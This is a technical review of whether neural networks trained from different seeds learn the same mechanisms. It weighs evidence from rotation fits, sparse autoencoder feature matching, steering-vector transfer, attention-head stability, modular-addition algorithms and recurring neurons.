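A uniformly random rotation is drawn from the Haar distribution, in which all orientations are equally likely. McCann supports this claim with the rotations' distance from the identity, their eigenvalues, and their distance from the nearest permutation.

For any orthogonal matrix $R$ of width $d$,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big[(R-I)^\top(R-I)\big] = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}R.$$

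Under the Haar distribution, flipping the sign of a row does not change how likely a matrix is, so every diagonal entry averages zero. The expected squared distance is therefore $2d$, and the distance itself is close to $\sqrt{2d}$, because the trace has a standard deviation of only 1. At width 512, $\sqrt{2d}$ is 32.00, and the measured average distance is 31.99.

However, a permutation that leaves no coordinate in place has only zeros on its diagonal. Its trace is zero, and its distance from the identity is exactly $\sqrt{2d}$. For example, swapping two coordinates gives

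$$\left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert^2 = 4 = 2d.$$

Random initialisation makes this distance almost inevitable. Renumbering a network's coordinates before training would only renumber them in the trained network, so the coordinate orders of two networks trained from different seeds are independent. The effect is the same as multiplying $R$ by a random permutation $P$. The average trace of $PR$ is the sum of all the entries of $R$ divided by $d$, which lies between −1 and 1 for any orthogonal matrix. At width 512, an average trace in that range gives a distance between 31.97 and 32.03, however the two networks are related. The measured value would have been about the same if one network had been a reordered copy of the other.

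The eigenvalues give little further information. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle, and under the Haar distribution their angles are spread almost evenly. McCann compared the measured angles with those of random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 for all 56 matrices together and between 0.0068 and 0.0104 for single matrices, with p-values of about 1.000.

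Random permutations would also pass the test. A permutation consists of cycles, and a cycle of length $\ell$ contributes $\ell$ evenly spaced angles. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average, so its angles depart from an even spread by at most about 7/512, or 0.014. The test on a single matrix would reject only a gap above about 0.06, because it assumes independent angles. The angles of one matrix are much more evenly spaced than independent draws, which is why the p-values are so close to 1.

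The distance to the nearest permutation is more informative, because it would be zero if the two streams were reordered copies of each other. McCann measured 29.6, only 7% less than the distance to the identity, so the streams are far from being reordered copies. McCann attributes the 7% difference to the matching algorithm, which can find some large entries in any random matrix, but gives no figure for random matrices.

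A rough calculation suggests that a uniformly random rotation would be slightly farther from its nearest permutation. The squared distance between a rotation $R$ and a permutation $P$ is $2d - 2\langle R,P\rangle$, so a distance of 29.6 means that the 512 entries of $R$ selected by $P$ average 0.144. In a random rotation of this width, the largest entry of a row averages only about 0.134. A permutation selects one entry from each row, at best the largest, so the nearest permutation would be at least 29.8 away. The gap is small, but larger than the reported spread of 0.03. It could mean that some coordinates correspond better than chance, or that the matching also allowed sign flips, which would lower the bound to about 29.6. Running the same procedure on random rotations would help distinguish these explanations.

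### Directions that the activations barely use

The distance from the identity counts all directions equally, even those in which the activations hardly vary, so it can be large when the activations have barely changed. For example, McCann fitted rotations between two versions of a bracket-matching network, saved at steps 30,000 and 58,000 of the same training run. At the input, the autoencoder transferred without any rotation, with an explained variance of at least 0.90, so the activations had changed little. Yet the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, close to the value of 11.31 for a random rotation.

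McCann infers that the coordinates drift most at the input, but a simpler explanation is that the data leave most of this rotation undetermined. The input vectors combine nine token embeddings with a six-dimensional position signal, so they span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. Any rotation of the other 49 gives the same fitting error. A rotation that is the identity on those 15 dimensions and random on the rest would be about $\sqrt{2\cdot 49}\approx 9.9$ from the identity.

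McCann reports that Pythia's activations before the first layer are also concentrated in few dimensions. A rotation between such activations can look uniformly random because noise determines most of it. Repeating the tests only on directions with substantial variance would avoid this problem.

In another comparison within one run, the rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia model was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity. It raised the explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.907 on the autoencoder's own activations. Rotations this close to the identity make up a tiny fraction of the rotation group, although McCann equates this distance with about half the group's volume. A distance of 16.81 implies a trace of about 371, while a uniformly random rotation rarely has a trace more than a few units from zero. *Features of SAEs are universal* calls this comparison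 the most dubious part of the experiment because it covers only one layer of one run.

### Evidence that individual axes matter

If the relation between two networks were uniformly random, randomly rotating one of them further would not change how well their individual coordinates match. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They used one set of sentences to pair each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, and measured the pairs' correlation on other sentences. They then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's activations.

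The correlation between Pythia-160M and other models averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs. One pair was two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds. Their correlation was higher, at 0.30 with the original axes, and fell by a similar amount after rotation. The original axes still did much worse than the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find, so the researchers describe the axes as partially canonical.

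This is evidence against exactly uniform rotations, but it does not rule out nearly uniform ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise cites findings that training breaks the residual stream's rotational symmetry and makes particular coordinates statistically unusual.

The optimiser is one possible cause. Sweeney proved that signed permutations are the only orthogonal transformations of the residual stream that AdamW always preserves, because other rotations mix squared gradients that AdamW stores separately. A rotation can therefore change how a network trains without changing its function, so training may not reach all rotated copies of a solution equally often.

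### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also compared the autoencoders' decoder directions, the directions that features add to the reconstruction. Without any rotation, at least 99% of the features in Pythia's intermediate layers had a match in another seed's autoencoder with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that decoders are similar across seeds but encoders use rotated coordinates, so decoder similarity is a misleading test of universality.

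These numbers conflict with the rotation hypothesis. If a uniformly random rotation related the two networks, the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other would be approximately normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.044$. The largest of 4,096 such cosines would average about 0.16. A cosine above 0.5 would almost never occur for even one feature, let alone for 99% of them.

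Rotating a network's residual stream affects everything that reads from it or writes to it, including both the encoder and the decoder of an autoencoder trained on it. Sweeney's rules for moving an autoencoder between coordinate systems therefore transform the two together. If the residual streams of two networks trained from different seeds differ by a random rotation, their autoencoders' decoders should differ by the same rotation.

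The match is also much better than other researchers have found between autoencoders trained on a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that 30% of features recurred. In a similar experiment, EleutherAI found about 53%, with more overlap for smaller autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found a single fitting counterpart for only 20% of decoder directions. These studies differ in autoencoder size and in what counts as a match, but changing the language model as well should lower the agreement.

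The matching rule is unlikely to explain the difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared assigning each feature its best match with requiring one-to-one pairs, and the two rules produced nearly identical sets of matched features.

McCann's autoencoders may all have started from the same random weights, but McCann does not report how they were initialised. With only 16 training tokens per feature, many decoder directions may have stayed close to where they started. They could still give good reconstructions, since 4,096 random directions easily span 512 dimensions. This explanation requires the encoders to have changed much more than the decoders, because otherwise the autoencoders would have transferred between seeds without a rotation.

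If the hypothesis is correct, matched features should mostly have the same index in both autoencoders, and the high cosines should disappear when each autoencoder starts from its own seed. If the cosines stay high, the networks' coordinates cannot differ by a uniformly random rotation.

Similar decoder directions do not show that two features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting in how many matched pairs the two features have similar effects on the output when each is removed. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11.

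### Steering vectors

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change what a model does. A simple way to find such a vector is to subtract the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another, for example negative sentences from positive ones. If the activations of two networks differ by a rotation, the same rotation should map a steering vector from one network to the other.

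McCann first applied steering vectors from one bracket-matching network, unchanged, to other networks with the same embedding and output matrices. One vector, which shifted the depth output, worked about equally well in the other networks. Another, which suppressed the signal for a broken sequence, needed about four times the strength. A third, meant to strengthen the signal for closing brackets, lowered accuracy in the other networks by 18 percentage points at a strength that had no effect in the original network.

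McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in Pythia models. All three changed the outputs of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the outputs of the model they were built from. McCann calls this inverted transfer and describes it as the result expected from a random rotation.

But these measurements do not show an inversion, because the measure on Pythia was KL divergence, which records how much the output changes but not in which direction. A vector unrelated to sentiment could also produce a large change by disrupting the computation. If the two networks' activations differed by a random rotation, the unchanged vector would be nearly perpendicular to the other network's own sentiment vector, rather than opposite to it, and as likely to point slightly toward it as away from it. Measuring the change in sentiment, and adding a random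 vector of the same length for comparison, would distinguish these cases.

The obvious way to test the hypothesis is to rotate the steering vector before transferring it. McCann states in the abstract that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors, but the paper's steering experiments use unrotated ones. *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts an improvement after rotation.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) transferred steering vectors between models that differ in much more than their seed, from a Gemma model to a Llama model. Rotating the vectors with a Procrustes fit worked best of the methods it compared. On average, the rotated vectors came within 5.6 points of vectors computed directly in the Llama model.

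Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used a different kind of vector. For each word and layer, they computed the direction in the residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. If $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final stream, averaged over many texts, and $u_t$ is the output vector for word $t$, this direction is

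$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

One study fitted a rotation between the activations of two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of vectors transferred with the best general linear map. When the models had different widths, the rotation was applied within a matched subspace.

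This is stronger evidence than McCann's scores because the test used words left out of the fit. The result also extended to images, where a rotated vector from a text-only Llama model made a vision–language model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. Murphy and Brostow point out that a general linear change of coordinates would alter the angles between word vectors. The rotation's success therefore suggests that a rotation describes the relation between the models well for directions that promote particular words.

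However, directions tied to words may be the easiest to match, because all the models have to produce the same vocabulary. The output vectors $u_t$ alone scored 0.64 between model families, on a scale where unrelated arrangements of words score 0 and identical ones score 1. Carrying the vectors back through the late layers raised the score to 0.78. Successfully transferring word directions does not show whether intermediate quantities, such as a count of open brackets, also correspond.

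Comparing how probes and steering vectors transfer between networks trained from different seeds would also test whether the networks differ by a rotation or by a more general linear map. A probe is a vector $w$ that reads a concept from an activation $h$ by computing $w^\top h$. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a steering vector transfers from network A to network B through the map from A to B, while a probe transfers through the transpose of the map from B to A. If B's first coordinate is twice A's and its second is half of A's, a steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 0.5) in B, while a probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). Under a rotation, both become the same vector.

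### Separately pretrained Qwen and TinyLlama models

Sweeney directly measured how well one model's activations predict another's on held-out text, using Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately. The fit used 70,656 activation vectors. The score $R^2$ is similar to explained variance, but compares one model's transformed activations with the other's at the same tokens.

| Map between the two models | Held-out $R^2$ |
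|---|---|
| None | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| General linear map | 0.467 |

Rotations are clearly better than reorderings, but a general linear map is much better than either. Part of its lead comes from scale. A rotation preserves length, so it cannot shrink the part of an activation that it fails to predict. If both models' activations have the same total variance and the transformed activations have correlation $\rho$ with their targets, then

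$$R^2 = 2\rho - 1,$$

while shrinking every prediction by the factor $\rho$ would raise this to $\rho^2$. For the rotation, $\rho$ is about 0.57, and shrinking would improve its score from 0.146 to about 0.33. For the permutation, the result would still be below 0.02.

Even with this correction, the rotation fits less well than the general map, which itself leaves more than half the variance unexplained. The general map is also not a symmetry of these models, because stretching the stream changes how normalisation affects it. The two Qwen models therefore differ by more than a choice of coordinates. They also differ in training data, so two seeds of one model might match better. The same measurement on the Pythia seeds would show whether they do, and by how much, and would be more informative about the rotation hypothesis than explained variance is.

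Although no permutation fits the whole stream, a few coordinates seem to correspond. Sweeney matched coordinates on each of three kinds of text (encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code) and kept those that had the same partner and sign every time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, the matches also had to agree on a fourth set of text. Fewer than one coordinate would be expected to pass by chance.

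Sweeney tested the signs by changing a coordinate in one model by eight standard deviations and its partner in the other by the same amount, then correlating the resulting changes in the output scores. The last two columns of the table cover only pairs with a negative sign.

| Models | Stable coordinates | Negative signs | Correlation, fitted sign | Correlation, sign removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
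| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 of 896 | 10 | 0.185 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 of 1,536 | 6 | 0.189 | −0.021 |
| TinyLlama, two pretraining runs | 10 of 2,048 | 3 | 0.169 | −0.051 |

The fitted sign gave a higher correlation for all 19 of these pairs. With smaller changes of two standard deviations, the smaller Qwen models had correlations of 0.132 with the fitted sign and −0.112 without it. One would expect this if the two coordinates had opposite orientations, since a small change in the wrong direction should roughly reverse the effect. The correlations are low, so even the stable coordinates only partly share a function.

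These coordinates also stand out in a fitted rotation. Sweeney fitted a rotation between the two smaller Qwen models at a single layer and, for each of the ten negative pairs, kept only the largest entry that the rotation assigned to the source coordinate. This entry matched the signed permutation's partner and sign in all ten cases. Using only that coordinate gave an average correlation of 0.185, compared with 0.175 using all 896. In a uniformly random rotation of this width, the largest entry would typically account for only about 1% of a coordinate's squared length.

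## Comparing mechanisms by quantities that do not depend on coordinates

Two networks can be compared without aligning them if the comparison uses only quantities that no symmetry changes. Suppose that a head in one network puts 90% of its attention on the previous token. Rotating the residual stream, or applying a symmetry to the matrices inside the head, leaves that figure at 90%. If no head in the other network has a figure close to 90%, the networks differ in more than their coordinates.

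Some common measurements do depend on coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that the cosine between two of a head's keys depends on the matrix $S$ inside the head. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but an allowed change can turn them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71, while adjusting the queries to keep every score the same. One published method saves memory by deleting stored keys according to these cosines, so it could delete different tokens in two copies of the same network that differ only by such a change.

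| Quantity | Symmetries that cannot change it | What still has to be matched |
|---|---|---|
| QK and OV products | Matrices inside heads | Rotation of the stream, order of heads |
| The same products read through the vocabulary | Matrices inside heads, rotation of the stream | Order of heads |
| Attention patterns on fixed text | Matrices inside heads, rotation of the stream | Order of heads |
| Neuron activations on fixed text | Matrices inside heads, rotation of the stream | Order of neurons, and their scale or sign in some designs |
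| Effect of ablating a component | All except reordering | Order of components |
| Output scores | All | Nothing |

Reading a product through the vocabulary means asking how a head treats pairs of tokens instead of pairs of coordinates. If $W_E$ holds the token embeddings and $M$ is a head's QK product, the table $W_E^\top M W_E$ gives the score that each token assigns to every other. A rotation cancels:

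$$(RW_E)^\top(RMR^\top)(RW_E) = W_E^\top M W_E.$$

The OV product works the same way, with the unembedding on the output side. These tables cover only the direct path from the embedding, but heads in later layers also take input from the outputs of earlier layers. Bento notes that the QK product still has another freedom, because adding the same amount to all of one query's scores changes the product but not the attention. Subtracting each row's average from the table removes this freedom.

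Each quantity also ignores something. Two heads can have identical attention patterns and write opposite vectors, so matching patterns do not establish matching mechanisms.

### Attention heads across retrained models

Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns in 26 model designs. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers. They trained these with Adam or AdamW, using 50 seeds for each design. The other two were 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, with five seeds each.

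To score a head $i$, they compared its attention pattern $A_i(p)$ on each of 100 prompts with the patterns of all heads in the same layer of another run $n$, kept the best match, and averaged over runs:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\big(A_i(p),\,A_j^{(n)}(p)\big).$$

If two runs differed only by a symmetry, every head would have a partner with a score of 1. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the first layer averaged about 1.0 and the fifth about 0.70. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones, and in all the designs with 8 or 12 layers the least stable layer was near the middle. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, but the best matches for heads in middle layers were spread more widely over neighbouring layers.

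A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because attention patterns have no negative entries and even unrelated heads resemble each other. Take one head that always attends to the current token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1n\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall would occur even if the heads were equally similar throughout.

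The dip in the middle layers may have a similar cause. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single network and found that those in the middle layers were the least like their neighbours. Early heads may therefore match well across runs partly because almost any pair of early heads would score well. If unrelated heads have a cosine of 0.9 in one layer and 0.4 in another, matched scores of 0.95 and 0.70 are each halfway between that layer's baseline and a perfect score of 1. Reporting the unrelated and matched scores for each layer would show how much of the dip remains once the baseline is taken into account.

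The matching rule also inflates the scores, because several heads can match the same partner. Suppose that both heads in a layer of network X attend to the previous token. In network Y, one head does so and the other has a different pattern, whose cosine similarity to the first is 0.2. Both of X's heads match Y's first head perfectly, so the layer scores 1. A one-to-one pairing would give 0.6, as would matching Y's heads to X's. Bali and colleagues present the rule as a way to avoid the Hungarian algorithm, but with 8 or 16 heads per layer the algorithm would take almost no time.

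AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, raised stability in the deeper models and in all models without feed-forward layers, but barely changed their prediction error. A symmetry cannot explain this result because it would leave the attention patterns unchanged. Weight decay might make heads more alike across seeds, or it might shrink queries and keys, which flattens attention and makes all heads look more similar. The within-network comparison could also distinguish these explanations.

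Bali and colleagues suspected that growing weights were a cause of instability because layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. The correlation between query matrix size and stability was negative in every design with more than two layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. In two-layer models, the correlation is calculated from only two points, so it can only be 1 or −1. The size of a query matrix also depends on the choice of coordinates inside the head.

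They found the residual stream more stable than the heads. They measured the stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs and then compares the two sets of similarities. Rotating either network's stream does not change the CKA value, so the streams do not need to be aligned first. But CKA and the cosine between attention patterns are on different scales, so a higher CKA value does not prove that the streams are more similar than the heads. A stable stream with less stable heads is at least plausible, since different heads can together write similar information to the stream.

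At least some unstable heads contributed to prediction. When Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero, unstable heads tended to matter more, relative to other heads in the same layer, in later layers than in early ones. The correlations within layers were small and noisy.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

Instead of matching whole patterns, one can define a head by a specific behaviour and look for it in every network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did this for attention to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

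$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1).$$

Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each model at 16 points in training, using sentences from English stories. In nearly all runs, strong attention to the previous token appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The curves of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Curves that each rise once and then level off tend to correlate highly anyway, so the narrow range of steps is better evidence of regularity.

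The location of these heads varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Symmetries cannot explain this, because they keep each head in its layer. Trott distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond: in function, position, time of development, relations to other components, and place in weight or activation space. The study tested timing and position but did not ablate the heads, so it leaves open whether they play the same part in prediction.

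In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured whether small changes to a head's weights that raise the overall loss also make a given next token more or less likely. Repeating this for all 16 heads of a small attention-only transformer gives each token a profile of 16 numbers. On two-dimensional maps of these profiles, groups such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases occupied similar regions in all four seeds. However, one direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the main model, and it mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or suppress a token, so the similarity between maps is weaker evidence that individual heads correspond.

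### Two ways to add on a clock

On some small tasks, researchers know the possible algorithms well enough to test directly which one a network uses. In modular addition, the network receives two numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. With $p=12$, this is arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p=59$. Many of the networks represented each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. One network usually has several circles. Zhong and colleagues identified two algorithms that start from these circles.

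The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. It multiplies coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb.$$

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average is

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

so it lies on a line through the centre whose direction gives half the angle of the sum. The network still has to double that angle. ReLU neurons can do so approximately, because they can compute absolute values, as $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z)+\text{ReLU}(-z)$, and

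$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the feed-forward layer's output for every input, but did not explain how the neurons produce that output.

The score for a possible answer $c$ differs by one factor:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

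On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, both 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 equal 1. Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. Pizza gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite and their average is close to the centre. For exact opposites, such as 1 and 7, every answer scores zero. Circles with other frequencies make up for these failures. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

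Two measures distinguish the algorithms without any alignment. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the two input embeddings. Pizza averages the embeddings and so treats them alike, which should give a value near 1, while an algorithm that multiplies them generally does not. Rotating the residual stream rotates both gradients in the same way, so the cosine does not change. Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these scores among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. Pizza gives low values because its correct-answer scores depend mainly on $a-b$.

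| | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

In the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%.

No symmetry can turn one of these networks into the other, because their output scores differ even where their answers agree. But the two also differ in design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the random seed. Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions across many runs. Pizza dominated when attention was mostly constant, and Clock when it was mostly ordinary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch from Pizza to Clock. They report that small changes in settings or initial weights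 can change which algorithm a network learns. Some networks appeared to combine the two. Others used neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of deeper ones, had embeddings that met the criterion for circles. How the rest work remained unexplained.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be determined from its remainders for several divisors. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a trained network narrows the answer to numbers close together on its circle, and several frequencies together determine one answer. With $p=59$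 and frequency 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, since $17\times7$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. When McCracken and colleagues renumbered the inputs in their order around the circle, individual neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks looked alike. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$.

The networks can share an algorithm at this level and still respond differently to an intervention. Making attention uniform should disrupt Clock, which relies on attention to multiply, but Pizza works with uniform attention.

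Differences in frequency have another explanation in a symmetry of the task. Multiplying $a$, $b$ and $c$ by the same non-zero number modulo 59 turns every correct sum into another correct sum. Depending on the number, it can turn frequency 17 into any other non-zero frequency. This is not a symmetry of the network, because it changes what the network outputs for a given input. Aligning the weights therefore cannot remove such differences, although one explanation may fit both networks after the numbers are relabelled. Relabelling multiplies every frequency in a network by the same number, so it cannot turn every set of frequencies into every other set.

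### Group composition across fifty seeds

Modular addition is a special case of group composition. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be applied one after another, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects, called $S_5$. Given two operations $a$ and $b$, the network must output the single operation $ab$ that has the same effect as applying both in sequence.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task using representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying matrices, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

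1. Look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them with the ReLU neurons to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each answer $c$ by the trace $\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c=ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which equals the Clock score up to a factor of two.

A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any combination that distinguishes the answers. Those of $S_5$ include the one-dimensional sign representation, which records only whether a reordering consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional standard representation. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the output scores had a correlation of 0.509 with the sign traces and 0.767 with the standard traces. The two sets of traces are uncorrelated, so the squared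 correlations can be added, and together the traces explain 84.8% of the variance. Removing the remaining variance did not change the loss.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on $S_5$ that differed only in their seed. Networks most often used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used more, and some used five-dimensional ones. No network learned the six-dimensional representation. They also trained feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups with four seeds each, and found the same family of solutions in all of them. They concluded that the evidence favours weak universality and counts against strong universality.

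The 50 runs are better evidence about seeds than the Clock and Pizza results, because the design and task stayed fixed. Weight symmetries cannot account for the variation between runs, because networks that rely on different representations give different patterns of output scores. Their embeddings also differ in rank, the number of independent directions they use, which no rotation or other invertible matrix can change. The sign and standard representations together need $1 + 4^2 = 17$ directions, while sign and a five-dimensional representation need $1 + 5^2 = 26$.

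Whether the networks multiply matrices is less certain. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found a different circuit in networks trained on $S_5$ and $S_6$, and supported this finding with ablations and other causal experiments. The circuit uses cosets, which are sets of related operations, such as the 24 reorderings in $S_5$ that send a particular object to a particular place. According to McCracken and colleagues, this finding contradicts the earlier claim because the training conditions were identical.

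The output scores do not show whether a network multiplies matrices or checks cosets. In the standard representation, the trace for a reordering is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The score for an answer $c$ is therefore the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. A network could calculate this by multiplying $4\times4$ matrices, or by checking which of 25 cosets contain $ab$ and counting how many of them also contain $c$. Removing the standard representation from the activations would disable both methods, because the 25 coset indicators span exactly the same 17 dimensions as a constant and the 16 matrix entries, so that test does not distinguish them either. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore agree on a coordinate-free quantity without it being clear which mechanism they use.

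### Neurons that recur

No one has a list of candidate algorithms for large language models, so researchers look for matching parts. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across models. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a counterpart in the other models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some switched off attention heads, some made the model's predictions more or less certain, and others raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of tokens.

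GPT-2's GELU neurons allow no symmetry except reordering. If the models were reordered copies, every neuron would have a counterpart with a correlation of 1, however the residual stream was rotated. The low share is therefore strong evidence against a neuron-by-neuron correspondence.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked neurons that recur across five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Most neurons that recurred at one checkpoint still recurred at later ones, particularly in deeper layers. Ablating the recurring neurons significantly affected the models' predictions, so these neurons contribute to the output as well as having similar activations.

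Two models can represent the same information even when only a small share of their neurons recur, because a single neuron in one model may correspond to a combination of neurons in the other. Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly to find such combinations.

### Autoencoders disagree even about one model

The features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed, which limits what one can learn by matching features between two models. Paulo and Belrose found this dependence in several layers of three language models. It was stronger for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token, than for ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activity, even when both used equally few features.

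*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often each feature recurs across 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. The autoencoders were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. A feature counted as recurring in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in that run. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs.

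| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Explained variance | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU gives each feature its own trained threshold. The design that reconstructs activations best is also the least reproducible of the three. Longer training improves reproducibility only up to a point. As TopK training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%.

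Given these figures, even if two language models had exactly the same features, separate TopK autoencoders trained in this way would match only about 75% of them by this criterion. A 60% match between models should therefore be compared with 75%, not 100%. Training two autoencoders on each model would measure that baseline. Using a single autoencoder for both models, as McCann did, avoids the dependence on the autoencoder's seed but requires a rotation, which brings back the alignment problem.

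The features that rarely recur are less important. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and respond more often to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. When the procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned than a plausible explanation is.

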